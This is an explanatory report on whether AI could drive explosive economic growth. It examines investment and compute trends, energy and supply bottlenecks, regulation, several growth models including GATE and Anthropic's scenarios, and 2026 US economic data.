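Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts 2026 AI investment at about 0.9% of world GDP. The US figure is $581 billion, or 1.8% of US GDP. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), and analysts expect them to invest about $800 billion in 2026.

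Suppose US AI investment keeps doubling every year while the economy grows by 5%. AI's share of GDP then rises by a factor of 2/1.05 a year and reaches 100% after

ln(1/0.018) / ln(2/1.05) = 6.2 years

If AI investment kept doubling every year, it would pass 20% of GDP, roughly what rich countries invest in everything, in under four years. Even if the economy grew by 30% a year, AI investment would equal all of GDP after 9.3 years. Its share of GDP stops rising only if the economy also doubles every year, so anyone who extends the spending trend past that date is assuming the explosive growth they set out to prove.

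The cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI thinks the trends it tracks will probably continue through 2030. At that rate, if the largest run cost $1 billion in 2026, the largest in 2030 would cost about $150 billion, which a few companies might be able to finance. After four more years of the same growth, the largest run would cost $22.5 trillion, about 70% of today's US GDP.

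Analysts expect spending growth to slow well before that. Goldman Sachs projects AI investment at 2.5% of US GDP in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. According to Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026), the bank's strategists expect growth in spending by the largest cloud companies to fall from about 100% in 2026 to 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028. If spending grew by 12% and computing per dollar kept rising by 49%, the computing bought each year would grow 1.7-fold, compared with 2.5-fold now. These forecasts could easily be too low, and Goldman Sachs thinks the consensus for 2027 is probably too low.

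Earlier investment booms suggest a ceiling on AI investment. Goldman Sachs finds that spending on past general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP. *AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (Slok, 2026) gives peaks of 1.2% for telecommunications in 2000 and 6.6% for housing in 2005. At its current pace, AI investment would take only about a year and a half to grow 2.8-fold, from 1.8% to 5% of GDP.

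AI might justify investing a larger share of output than railways or telephones did. Using a climate and economy model, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, calculate that the best share of output to invest in AI in 2100 is 3.3% if AI resembles the computer boom, and 12.7% if it resembles the Industrial Revolution and governments hold warming to 2°C. Growth in the second case reaches only 4.1% a year, so the model is of little use for judging an economy growing at 30%.

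Companies are also running out of their own cash. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an analyst's estimate that the four largest cloud companies will spend about $600 billion more through 2028 than their businesses generate, even assuming spending well below the consensus forecast. They have to borrow or sell shares to cover the gap. The Tribune's *Tech giants AI spending to exceed USD 1 trillion in 2027* (2026) reports a finding by the bank UBS that demand for their bonds has weakened. But an analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

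### What remains if spending stops growing

Growth in effective compute comes from higher spending, better chips and better algorithms. The table shows what happens to each if companies keep spending the same amount every year. In the last column, algorithms also improve more slowly because researchers have less new computing power for experiments.

| Growth per year | Current trend | Flat spending | Flat spending, slower algorithms |
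|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | × 3.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Computing per dollar | × 1.49 | × 1.49 | × 1.49 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | × 2.5 | × 2.5 | × 1.25 |
| Effective compute | × 13 | × 3.7 | × 1.9 |

On a log scale, spending accounts for about half of the current trend, algorithms for a little over a third and chips for the rest. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses similar growth factors of 3.57 for investment, 1.4 for hardware and 2.8 for algorithms.

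The last column may be closer to the truth than the middle one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extrapolates from experiments and finds that two changes could account for most of the measured progress in algorithms between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was DeepMind's discovery that developers should train smaller models on more text. Both help more as training runs get larger, so part of the measured progress may have come from growth in computing.

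In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model METR's time horizons as dependent on effective compute, with compute for experiments as the only input to better algorithms. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. If spending stayed flat, the exponential growth rate of compute would fall to about a quarter of its present level, and a seven-month doubling time for the horizon would lengthen to more than two years.

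To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers used the same methods for models of different sizes. Time horizon plotted against training compute followed roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes over about four orders of magnitude, though the line flattened a little at the top. They don't regard two families as decisive evidence.

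They then used OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, a model that completes half of all month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes 80% of them is delayed by seven years. These dates are probably outdated, because METR's horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month trend. OpenAI has also raised its spending, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI. Their model also assumes that a software-only explosion can't happen, so the delays apply only if AI researchers can't make up for scarce chips.

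Companies might choose to slow down even if they could raise the money. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) compares the fivefold yearly growth in computing used for training with the growth rate that would maximise a developer's profits. Under most assumptions about demand, actual growth exceeds that rate. The two match only if customers' willingness to pay falls off very slightly as models get better.

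### Electricity, chips and construction

The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, raises the 2030 figure to about 1,000, with AI facilities responsible for about 75% of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Electricity use by AI data centres grew by 50% in 2025. At that rate, it would reach 7.6 times its 2025 level by 2030, but the IEA expects it only to triple.

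The world as a whole has plenty of electricity for AI scaling. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that total consumption will rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027. That increase is more than four times what all data centres used in 2025.

A few hundred TWh would also supply a substantial amount of AI labour. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) starts from a high projection of 326 TWh for AI in the United States in 2028, about 7% of US generation. At the efficiency of 2024 models, that would produce 6.5 × 10^17 tokens a year. If an hour of human work takes 1 million tokens and a person works 2,000 hours a year, this is equivalent to 325 million workers, about twice the US labour force. At 10 million tokens an hour, it is equivalent to about 33 million workers. Training would use some of the electricity, but the energy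 needed per task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. However, a single request to an agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

The difficulty is getting power and equipment to particular places quickly. The table combines Epoch AI's figure for data centres with the IEA's estimates for equipment and power projects, as reported in the newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in* and TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*.

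| Item | Time to deliver or build |
|---|---|
| High-end memory chips | 1–2 years |
| Data centre of one gigawatt | about 2 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | 5 years |
| Renewable power plants | 1–5 years |
| New transmission lines | 3–5 times as long as renewable plants |

If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would be almost a hundred times larger by the time a gas turbine ordered today arrived. Companies can order turbines early, but they would have to order for demand that few lenders would believe in.

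Epoch AI found that shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, rather than of the processors themselves, limited AI chip output in 2025. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and advanced packaging is the step that joins the two. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

Construction is still moving fast. The IEA has tracked 93 large AI sites by satellite. Their capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to about 17 in two years and should reach about 50 when they are complete. The largest known site holds the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, and a planned Meta site should hold 3.7 million by January 2028. That implies the largest site will grow about 2.2-fold a year, well short of the fivefold annual growth in training computing. Developers can cover the difference for a while by connecting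 several sites or training for longer.

Companies' data centre plans are a poor guide to what they will build. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the local grids can supply at their peak, and the IEA expects some never to go ahead. Some developers want to generate their own electricity instead, but only 5.6 of the 70 gigawatts of on-site capacity they have proposed are under construction. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, which adds to the queue for turbines.

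Because of these delays, the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) keeps its central outlook for 2030 close to the 2025 version, despite the surge in spending and use since then. The outlook allows for more growth after 2030, once new factories and power plants are running.

### How fast machines could build more machines

Data centres are a small part of what explosive growth would need. Economic output includes houses, food, vehicles and medical care, so growth of 30% a year requires factories, mines and robots to multiply as well.

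Few estimates exist of how fast an automated industrial base could double. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Erdil and Besiroglu, cites a 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which growth rises to about 40% a year after machines take over most work, so that output doubles about every two years. China's growth once reached about 15% a year, which doubles output in about five years, and Erdil and Besiroglu argue that going from 15% to 30% isn't implausible when AI can help with the building. China is an imperfect precedent, though, because it lacked AI's help but could copy factories that existed elsewhere and move workers out of farming.

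Build times set a limit that is easy to calculate. Take the fully automated economy in which output is proportional to capital, and suppose every machine starts work T years after its owner pays for it. The machines that arrive this year were financed by the smaller economy of T years ago, so the growth rate g satisfies

g + δ = s × A / (1 + g)^T

As before, s is the share of output invested, A is output per unit of capital and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. The table uses an A of 1.75 and a δ of 5%, which give exactly 30% growth when there is no delay and 20% of output is invested.

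| Delay | Growth, 20% invested | Doubling time | Growth, 40% invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2.6 years | 65% |
| 1 year | 23% | 3.3 years | 44% |
| 2 years | 20% | 3.9 years | 34% |
| 5 years | 14% | 5.5 years | 21% |

A two-year delay, about the time it takes to build a large data centre, cuts growth by a third, but doubling investment more than makes up for the loss. With a five-year delay, growth stays below 30% whether or not investment doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years reduced growth only slightly, so the size of the effect depends on the model. AI could also shorten the delays by running construction sites and factories around the clock.

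Robots may cost more than computing. Computing alone could use up the $15,000 that Erdil and Besiroglu's model allows for each replacement worker in a country that invests 20% of its output. They note that industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each in 2015. Adding a robot at that price would bring the cost of each replacement worker to $115,000, and the country would have to invest 83% of its output. A robot that works day and night might do the work of four people, which would cut the requirement to about 31%. Mass production could cut it further, and many jobs don't need a robot.

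Land and energy leave more room for growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that buildings and cities cover about 1.5% of habitable land. If land and energy use rose in proportion to output, growth of 30% a year would cover all habitable land in 16 years and use all the sunlight in about 26. Explosive growth could therefore start but would eventually hit these limits, though better efficiency would delay them. Minerals could limit growth sooner because a few countries control the supply. The IEA reports that advanced power electronics depend on inputs from a few producers, notably China, and that trade restrictions have already targeted these inputs.

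Climate damage would reduce AI's economic gains more slowly. When Ye and colleagues assume weak climate policy and an AI boom like the Industrial Revolution, warming in 2100 is 0.8°C higher and climate costs cancel about a quarter of those gains. An optimal carbon tax reduces that loss to about 1%.

### Adoption and regulation

Machines won't necessarily be used for every job they can do. Cunningham and colleagues make this distinction even for AI research, where companies might keep people on because of regulation or slow adoption. The barriers are higher elsewhere. A law can require a licensed doctor to sign a prescription, and a company may keep a person in charge because it would be liable for an AI system's mistakes. Erdil and Besiroglu write that governments could require human supervision in courtrooms and hospitals, and could also limit large training runs and the use of copyrighted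 data.

The effect on growth depends on how much work such rules cover. With a σ of one third and workers free to move into the jobs that remain, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives an eightfold rise in output if people must keep 25% of tasks. Over ten years, that is growth of 23% a year. If people must keep only 5%, output rises almost ninetyfold, or 57% a year over the same ten years. Rules for a few professions would therefore not prevent explosive growth, while a general requirement for human approval might. Both results assume unlimited AI work on every other task.

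Local opposition, mostly over electricity prices and the environment, is already slowing some data centre projects. The IEA finds no consistent link between data centres and higher prices. Prices can fall when a grid has spare capacity and can rise when households help to pay for new power lines. Regulators decide who pays, so this obstacle is partly political.

Proposals made in 2026 to pace frontier AI development would instead slow the arrival of better models. By Ord's argument about generation times, a rule requiring at least three months between generations would rule out a singularity. But if each of the 40 generations in a decade made software 20% more efficient, software would still be about 1,500 times as efficient by the end of the decade. A short wait would therefore limit how fast the feedback loop runs more than how far it eventually goes.

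Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for allowing AI would be enormous and countries would fear falling behind. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, and expect it to be harder to hold back than nuclear power. They also note that Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out anyway, and Parliament repealed the bans by the 1840s. However, Britain was trying to keep technology from foreigners who wanted it, so its failure is less relevant to voters who oppose a data centre in their own town or a profession that uses its licences to keep AI out.

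With large returns, companies could also pay to remove physical obstacles. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that the electricity for AI in their high 2028 projection would cost about $23 billion at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour. That is 4% of what companies are investing in AI in the United States this year, so they could pay several times the normal price for power without adding much to their total spending. High prices have already drawn in suppliers, and orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025.

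Still, until manufacturers have built new factories, a high bid mostly moves a buyer up the queue and makes someone else wait longer. Large returns also can't pay for anything until they arrive. According to Al Bayan, the Goldman strategists estimate that users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications, about 3% of US GDP, for the cloud companies to earn strong returns on what they are building now.

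## What do models that combine these steps predict, and why do they differ?

Automation, output and investment affect one another, so some researchers have built models that simulate them together. Tom Davidson's 2023 model estimates how quickly AI could go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it. GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, simulates how computing affects world output and predicts growth above 20% a year within a few years. Anthropic's 2026 scenarios start from assumptions about AI adoption, and growth in 2030 reaches at most 15%.

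### Davidson's takeoff model

Forecasters had already estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI system that matches people at all cognitive work. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take AI to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and firms could set it up within a year. Automating the first 20% would be worth about $10 trillion a year, a fifth of what the world pays for labour.

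Davidson's best guess is that training the final system takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the 20% system, though anything from 10 to 100 million times as much seemed plausible. The model then calculates how fast developers would close that gap by spending more, buying better chips and improving their software.

| Version of the model | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 |
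| More realistic limits on investment and research | 12 |
| AI also does part of the research and production | 5 |
| Median when all inputs are uncertain | 3 |

Help from AI cuts the time from 12 years to 5, the largest change in the table. The median is even lower, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Ten percent of simulations finish within 0.8 years, and 10% take more than 12.5.

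In the simple calculation, effective compute grows about threefold a year on average. It is currently growing about 13-fold a year, which would multiply it by 10,000 in 3.6 years without any help from AI. But half of that growth comes from rising spending, which cannot continue for long.

The three-year figure describes what AI could do, and putting AI to use would take longer. In a companion post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson guesses that AI would take about ten years to go from being used in 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, provided that AI systems do what people intend.

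### GATE: from computing to world output

*GATE* (2025) keeps Davidson's link between computing and automation and adds a full model of the world economy. AI can do 10% of tasks until training uses about 4 × 10^30 effective operations. Each further tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do all tasks at 10^36.5.

The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations. In GATE, using more computing on each task can have the same effect as increasing training compute up to 300-fold. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, the automated share of tasks would start rising after about two years and reach 100% after seven and a half, when effective compute reached the 10^36.5 operations that GATE assumes full automation requires. That requirement is based on comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and Epoch AI accepts anything from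 10^33 to 10^41. Across that range, full automation would take between 4 and 11 years at the same growth rate.

GATE also counts the "digital workers" that the available chips can run. Each needs between 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest. The computing available for running AI at the start of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 10^28 operations a year, would support only 10,000 workers on the hardest tasks.

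AI and human workers produce output using ordinary capital. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is about 0.61, so tasks are complements. To make people as well off as possible over time, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption, chips, ordinary capital, and research on chips and software. Expanding too quickly wastes money, especially on chips. Higher output pays for more computing, which automates more tasks.

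Potlogea and Ho report that growth in the default simulation can pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do roughly 50% to 70% of them. The simulation gives 23% growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

The planner's investment is even further from reality. The optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, whereas the largest technology companies actually invested a little over $400 billion. Full automation would capture much of the $50 trillion a year that the world pays for labour, so reaching it sooner is worth even enormous costs.

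Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, although they are not sure what explains it. But the model's planner knows how much computing full automation requires and counts every benefit to society as a return. A real company has to guess the requirement, and competition may pass most of its gains to customers. If the planner gives even odds that automation stops at 30% of tasks and counts only a tenth of the effect of its research spending, initial investment falls from 24% of output to about 15%. That is still far above actual spending, so something else in the model must be wrong or missing.

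### Adding frictions to GATE

Epoch AI added these two frictions, and a third that stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks, because the default results were so extreme. With all three, the model predicts growth of 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies. Growth still becomes explosive near full automation.

The third friction can matter a lot before full automation. Suppose digital workers are plentiful and AI's share of tasks rises from 40% to 50%. Effective labour supply rises by 59% if displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, and by 32% if they cannot. With σ at 0.3, the gains are 30% and 8%. These limits disappear at full automation, because no tasks are left that only people can do.

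GATE's most doubtful assumption for the real economy may be that tasks differ only in how much computing they need. In the model, more computing eventually automates nursing and plumbing just as it automates programming, without anyone having to build robots. Epoch AI says the distinction between cognitive and manual work probably matters a great deal, but that good data for modelling it don't exist.

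Other omissions make the predicted growth too slow. In the model, technology outside AI never improves, so AI cannot speed up research in medicine or energy. The equations also rule out a software explosion in which AI improves rapidly but the economy does not grow rapidly. Potlogea and Ho therefore argue against near-certainty on either side, but they are particularly puzzled by economists who are confident that growth will stay normal.

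### Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues leave computing out of their model. They choose how much work AI does in 2030 and calculate the effects on output, wages and jobs. Their starting values for mid-2026 come from data on AI use.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work in which people use AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
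| Share of human work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving where people use AI | 26–36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Part of AI's work that needs no person | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The fast growth in the extreme scenario comes from the assumption that the share of work done with AI rises 21-fold in three and a half years. The cost savings raise total factor productivity by 13.4%, compared with an economy without AI. Most of the remaining gain in output comes from investment. AI raises the return on capital, and the capital stock ends up 56% larger.

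Labour's share of income falls because once AI does a task alone, the whole wage for that task goes to the owners of capital, even if the cost saving is small. Output is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but total labour income is almost unchanged. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower, while other workers earn 34% more because their labour has become relatively scarce. Displaced office workers take time to find other work, and unemployment reaches 11.9%.

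AI adds little through innovation because, in any given year, research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, so AI enlarges the research budget only by enlarging the economy. In the extreme scenario, the larger budget would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but only 0.6% of that arrives by 2030. New ideas also don't help AI take over more tasks, because Korinek and colleagues set the pace of automation in advance. Any effect of AI improving itself has to be included in the pace they choose.

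Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that, for these reasons, the model "cannot generate the singularities" of earlier growth theory. The model also assumes that AI never does physical work, and the simulations stop at 2030 largely because robots could make that assumption wrong later. Under the model's equations, even infinitely productive AI in every cognitive task would make the economy a little less than six times larger, so growth of 15% could last only for a limited time.

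The model also comes from Anthropic, which sells AI and has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will be powerful. Anthropic estimated how much work AI affects partly from the use of its own product, Claude. However, two of the five authors, Korinek and Charles Jones, are established growth economists, and the extreme scenario includes unemployment that an AI company would have little reason to advertise. Anyone can put different numbers into the published equations or Anthropic's online tool. Anthropic also reports that more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

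### The models side by side

The table adds the two simulations from earlier sections, by Jones and Tonetti and by Davidson and colleagues.

| Model | What sets the pace of automation | σ | Research feedback | Physical work | Frictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Effective compute in the largest training run | Tasks are complements | AI speeds up research on chips and software | Left out of the 20–100% measure | Limits on investment, no delay in adoption | AI can do all cognitive tasks about 3 years after 20% |
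| *GATE*, 2025 | Effective compute, which a planner buys | 0.61 | More spending improves chips and software, other technology is fixed | Needs only more computing | Costs of fast expansion, three optional frictions | Growth above 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks |
| Korinek and colleagues, 2026, extreme scenario | The authors choose it | 0.5 | Research grows with GDP but does not affect automation | AI never does it | Slow job changes, sticky wages, limited capital | 15.4% growth in 2030 |
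| Jones and Tonetti, 2026 | Better machines, improving at the historical rate or as fast as in the computer industry | 0.3 | New ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks | Machines take it over gradually | Weak links | 2.5% growth by 2075, or infinite output before 2060 |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | The authors choose it: all software research, 5% elsewhere | 1 | AI speeds up research on software, chips and other technology | Part of the 5% | No weak links | Infinite output within six years |

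Two of the five models assume a pace of automation, and two others calculate it from computing. Only Jones and Tonetti base it on how quickly machines took over work in the past.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The equations of Korinek and colleagues are simple enough to solve again with different inputs. In the extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32% above the no-AI level, or 43% above it if displaced workers can change jobs immediately. The next table starts from the 43% result and changes one assumption at a time.

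| Change to the extreme scenario | Output in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| No change | +43% |
| Unlimited capital at today's rate of return | +58% |
| AI is 5 times as productive as people in its tasks, instead of 2.2 times | +58% |
| Ten times as much research effort from mid-2026 | +85% |
| Machines also do 48% of physical work, the same share as for cognitive work | +86% |
| AI does all cognitive work | +135% |

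Giving AI more of the work changes the predictions most. Raising research effort tenfold also has a large effect, so the small innovation effect in Anthropic's paper depends on its assumption that research grows only with GDP. A tenfold increase would require AI to do most research tasks, including laboratory work, and Korinek and colleagues expect physical tasks to hold research back.

The value of σ has little effect on the extreme scenario but a large effect if AI becomes much more productive.

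| σ | AI 2.2 times as productive | AI infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +42% | +61% |
| 0.5 | +43% | +91% |
| 0.75 | +46% | +248% |

When AI only about doubles productivity on a task, the task still costs enough that the weak links barely limit output. Economists who disagree about σ may therefore give similar forecasts for 2030 and very different ones for 2050.

The pace of automation explains much of the difference between the models. In Jones and Tonetti's historical data, the share of tasks left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, it shrinks by about 8% a year. In GATE, it would shrink by about 19% in the first year after automation starts to rise, if effective compute grew 13-fold a year. Davidson's guess that AI would take ten years to go from doing 20% of tasks to 95% implies a decline of about 24% a year. Definitions of a task differ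 across these sources, so the comparison is rough.

By the earlier calculation, growth above 30% would require that share to halve every four or five years, or shrink by roughly 13% to 16% a year. Anthropic's extreme scenario is below that range, while GATE and Davidson's guess are above it. The calculation assumes that AI's work costs almost nothing, so growth would be slower while AI remains expensive.

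Delays matter for the same reason. If the extreme scenario took seven years instead of three and a half to reach the same output gain, AI's average contribution to growth would fall from about 8 percentage points a year to 4. None of the models has a measured rate for the years ahead. GATE and Davidson infer the rate from computing, but GATE's own range for the computing needed for full automation spans a factor of 100 million.

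Anthropic's inputs are easier to check, because companies and statistical agencies can measure how often workers use AI and how much time it saves. All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 figures for how much work AI can affect and how often people use it, though they assume different time savings. Almost all of the difference between their results comes after 2027.

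## Does economic data show an acceleration yet?

Official statistics up to the third quarter of 2026 show ordinary growth. The US economy was about 2.3% larger than a year earlier, and output per hour of work had risen by about as much. This is weak evidence for choosing between the models, because Anthropic's three scenarios hardly differ before 2027. But an acceleration might first be visible in other data, such as how much income goes to the owners of machines or what firms invest in.

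### Nordhaus's six tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017, final version 2021) proposed six tests for early signs of acceleration. The tests come from a model with two inputs, labour and information capital (computers, software and the like). In the model, the workforce stays constant, information capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs (σ) is 1.25.

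Because σ is above 1, firms keep replacing labour with the improving capital, whose share of income rises towards 100%. Eventually, information capital mostly produces more information capital, and growth speeds up without limit. This takes about 70 years in the simulation. With σ below 1, capital's share shrinks towards zero, and income per person eventually stops growing. Nordhaus dates the singularity to the year when growth passes 20%, below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

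If an economy were on the accelerating path, studies should find σ above 1, and productivity should grow faster each decade. Capital's share of income should rise. The capital stock should grow faster than output, and computers and software should make up a growing share of it.

The remaining test is whether poor statistics hide signs of an acceleration. If statisticians underestimate how much computers improve, an airline that fills more seats with better software would seem to become more productive for no visible reason. Measured productivity growth should then speed up in industries that use computers.

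| Sign of acceleration | Nordhaus's evidence | Nordhaus's verdict | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above 1 | 1.08 or 0.66 for 1948–2014, depending on the method | Ambiguous | Use of AI rises slightly more than in proportion as its price falls |
| Faster productivity growth | TFP grew 1.0% a year in 2000–14, far below its 1950s peak | Negative | Output per hour has grown 2.2% a year since 2019 |
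| Rising capital share of income | Up about 0.47 points a year since 2000 | Positive, but a singularity only around 2100 | 47%, a record |
| Capital outgrowing output | Ratio fell 0.2% a year in 2000–12 | Negative | Business investment is growing several times faster than output |
| Rising share of information capital | Software, research and similar assets rose from 4.6% of capital in 1990 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive, but more than 100 years away | Investment in information equipment is growing by more than 30% a year |
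| Faster productivity growth outside computing | No general speed-up in 1987–2014 | Negative | Software price revisions have raised measured GDP growth |

The economist Robin Hanson counts four of the six predictions as rejected in *Failed Singularity Model*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Nordhaus was a little more cautious about σ, because his estimate is above 1 only if technology favoured neither capital nor labour over the period, which nobody knows.

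### GDP and productivity in 2026

US growth has varied widely from quarter to quarter. The economy grew at an annual rate of 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 and 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). In the first and second quarters of 2026 it grew at 2.5% and 2.2%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The four quarters together give the 2.3% for the year. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) gives a recent average of about 3% a year for the world economy.

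Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It rose by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. The 2.1% figure predates the upward revision of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, which could raise the figure to about 2.4%.

Productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year in the current business cycle, up from 1.5% in the previous one, which ran from 2007 to 2019. But 2.2% is also the average since 1947, and the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT was released. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) attributes much of the recent growth to recovery from 2022, when firms hired so many people that output per hour fell.

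The share of income that goes to workers gives more support to the accelerating path. It fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47.0% is the broad measure of capital's share that Nordhaus used. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year once capital's share passes 80%. At a rise of 0.47 points a year, capital's share would take about 70 years to reach that level. AI also seems to have caused only a small part of the fall in labour's share so far. Ye and colleagues cite an estimate that it may have lowered the share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points.

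A straight line may be the wrong way to extend this trend. In Nordhaus's model, capital's share divided by labour's share is proportional to

(B × K / L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where K is capital, B its productivity and L labour. With σ at 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, so moving capital's share from 47% to 80% takes about 1,900 times as much effective capital per worker. If B rises by 10% a year, that takes 79 years without any additional machines. If B rose by 49% a year, the recent gain in computing per dollar for AI chips, it would take 19. But chips are a small part of what firms own, and buildings and vehicles improve slowly, which is why the make-up of the capital stock matters as much as capital's share of income.

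That make-up is probably changing. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%. But The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that computer prices rose at a rate of 13.1% in the same quarter, after falling for decades. In Nordhaus's model, firms buy more computers because computers get cheaper. Firms that buy more while prices rise are competing for scarce equipment, so their spending is not evidence of whether σ is above 1.

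Revisions to software prices can change growth figures. *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that third-quarter investment was revised up mainly because of software, after statisticians revised their software prices. The whole revision raised the level of GDP by about 0.2%. In the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast, one of those Cunningham lists, that is also the most AI adds to productivity in any single year.

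### Building data centres

AI can raise GDP when companies build data centres and again when people use AI to produce more. So far the building is much easier to find in the national accounts, but imports offset much of its contribution to GDP. When a US company buys a $30,000 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000, so GDP does not change. Production at home, such as construction work and software written in the United States, does add to GDP. Fortune (2026), citing a study by the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, reports that AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025.

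The published estimates differ mainly in how they treat these imports. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculates that before subtracting imports, technology investment accounted for about half of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter, even after subtracting imported parts. Net imports of computers and parts alone subtracted 0.45 points. In the third quarter, AI-related investment and imports roughly cancelled out, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

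Estimates for 2025 are well below the first-quarter figure. The research firm Capital Economics estimates the contribution at 0.3 points and expects about the same in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026). Goldman Sachs estimates it at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year*.

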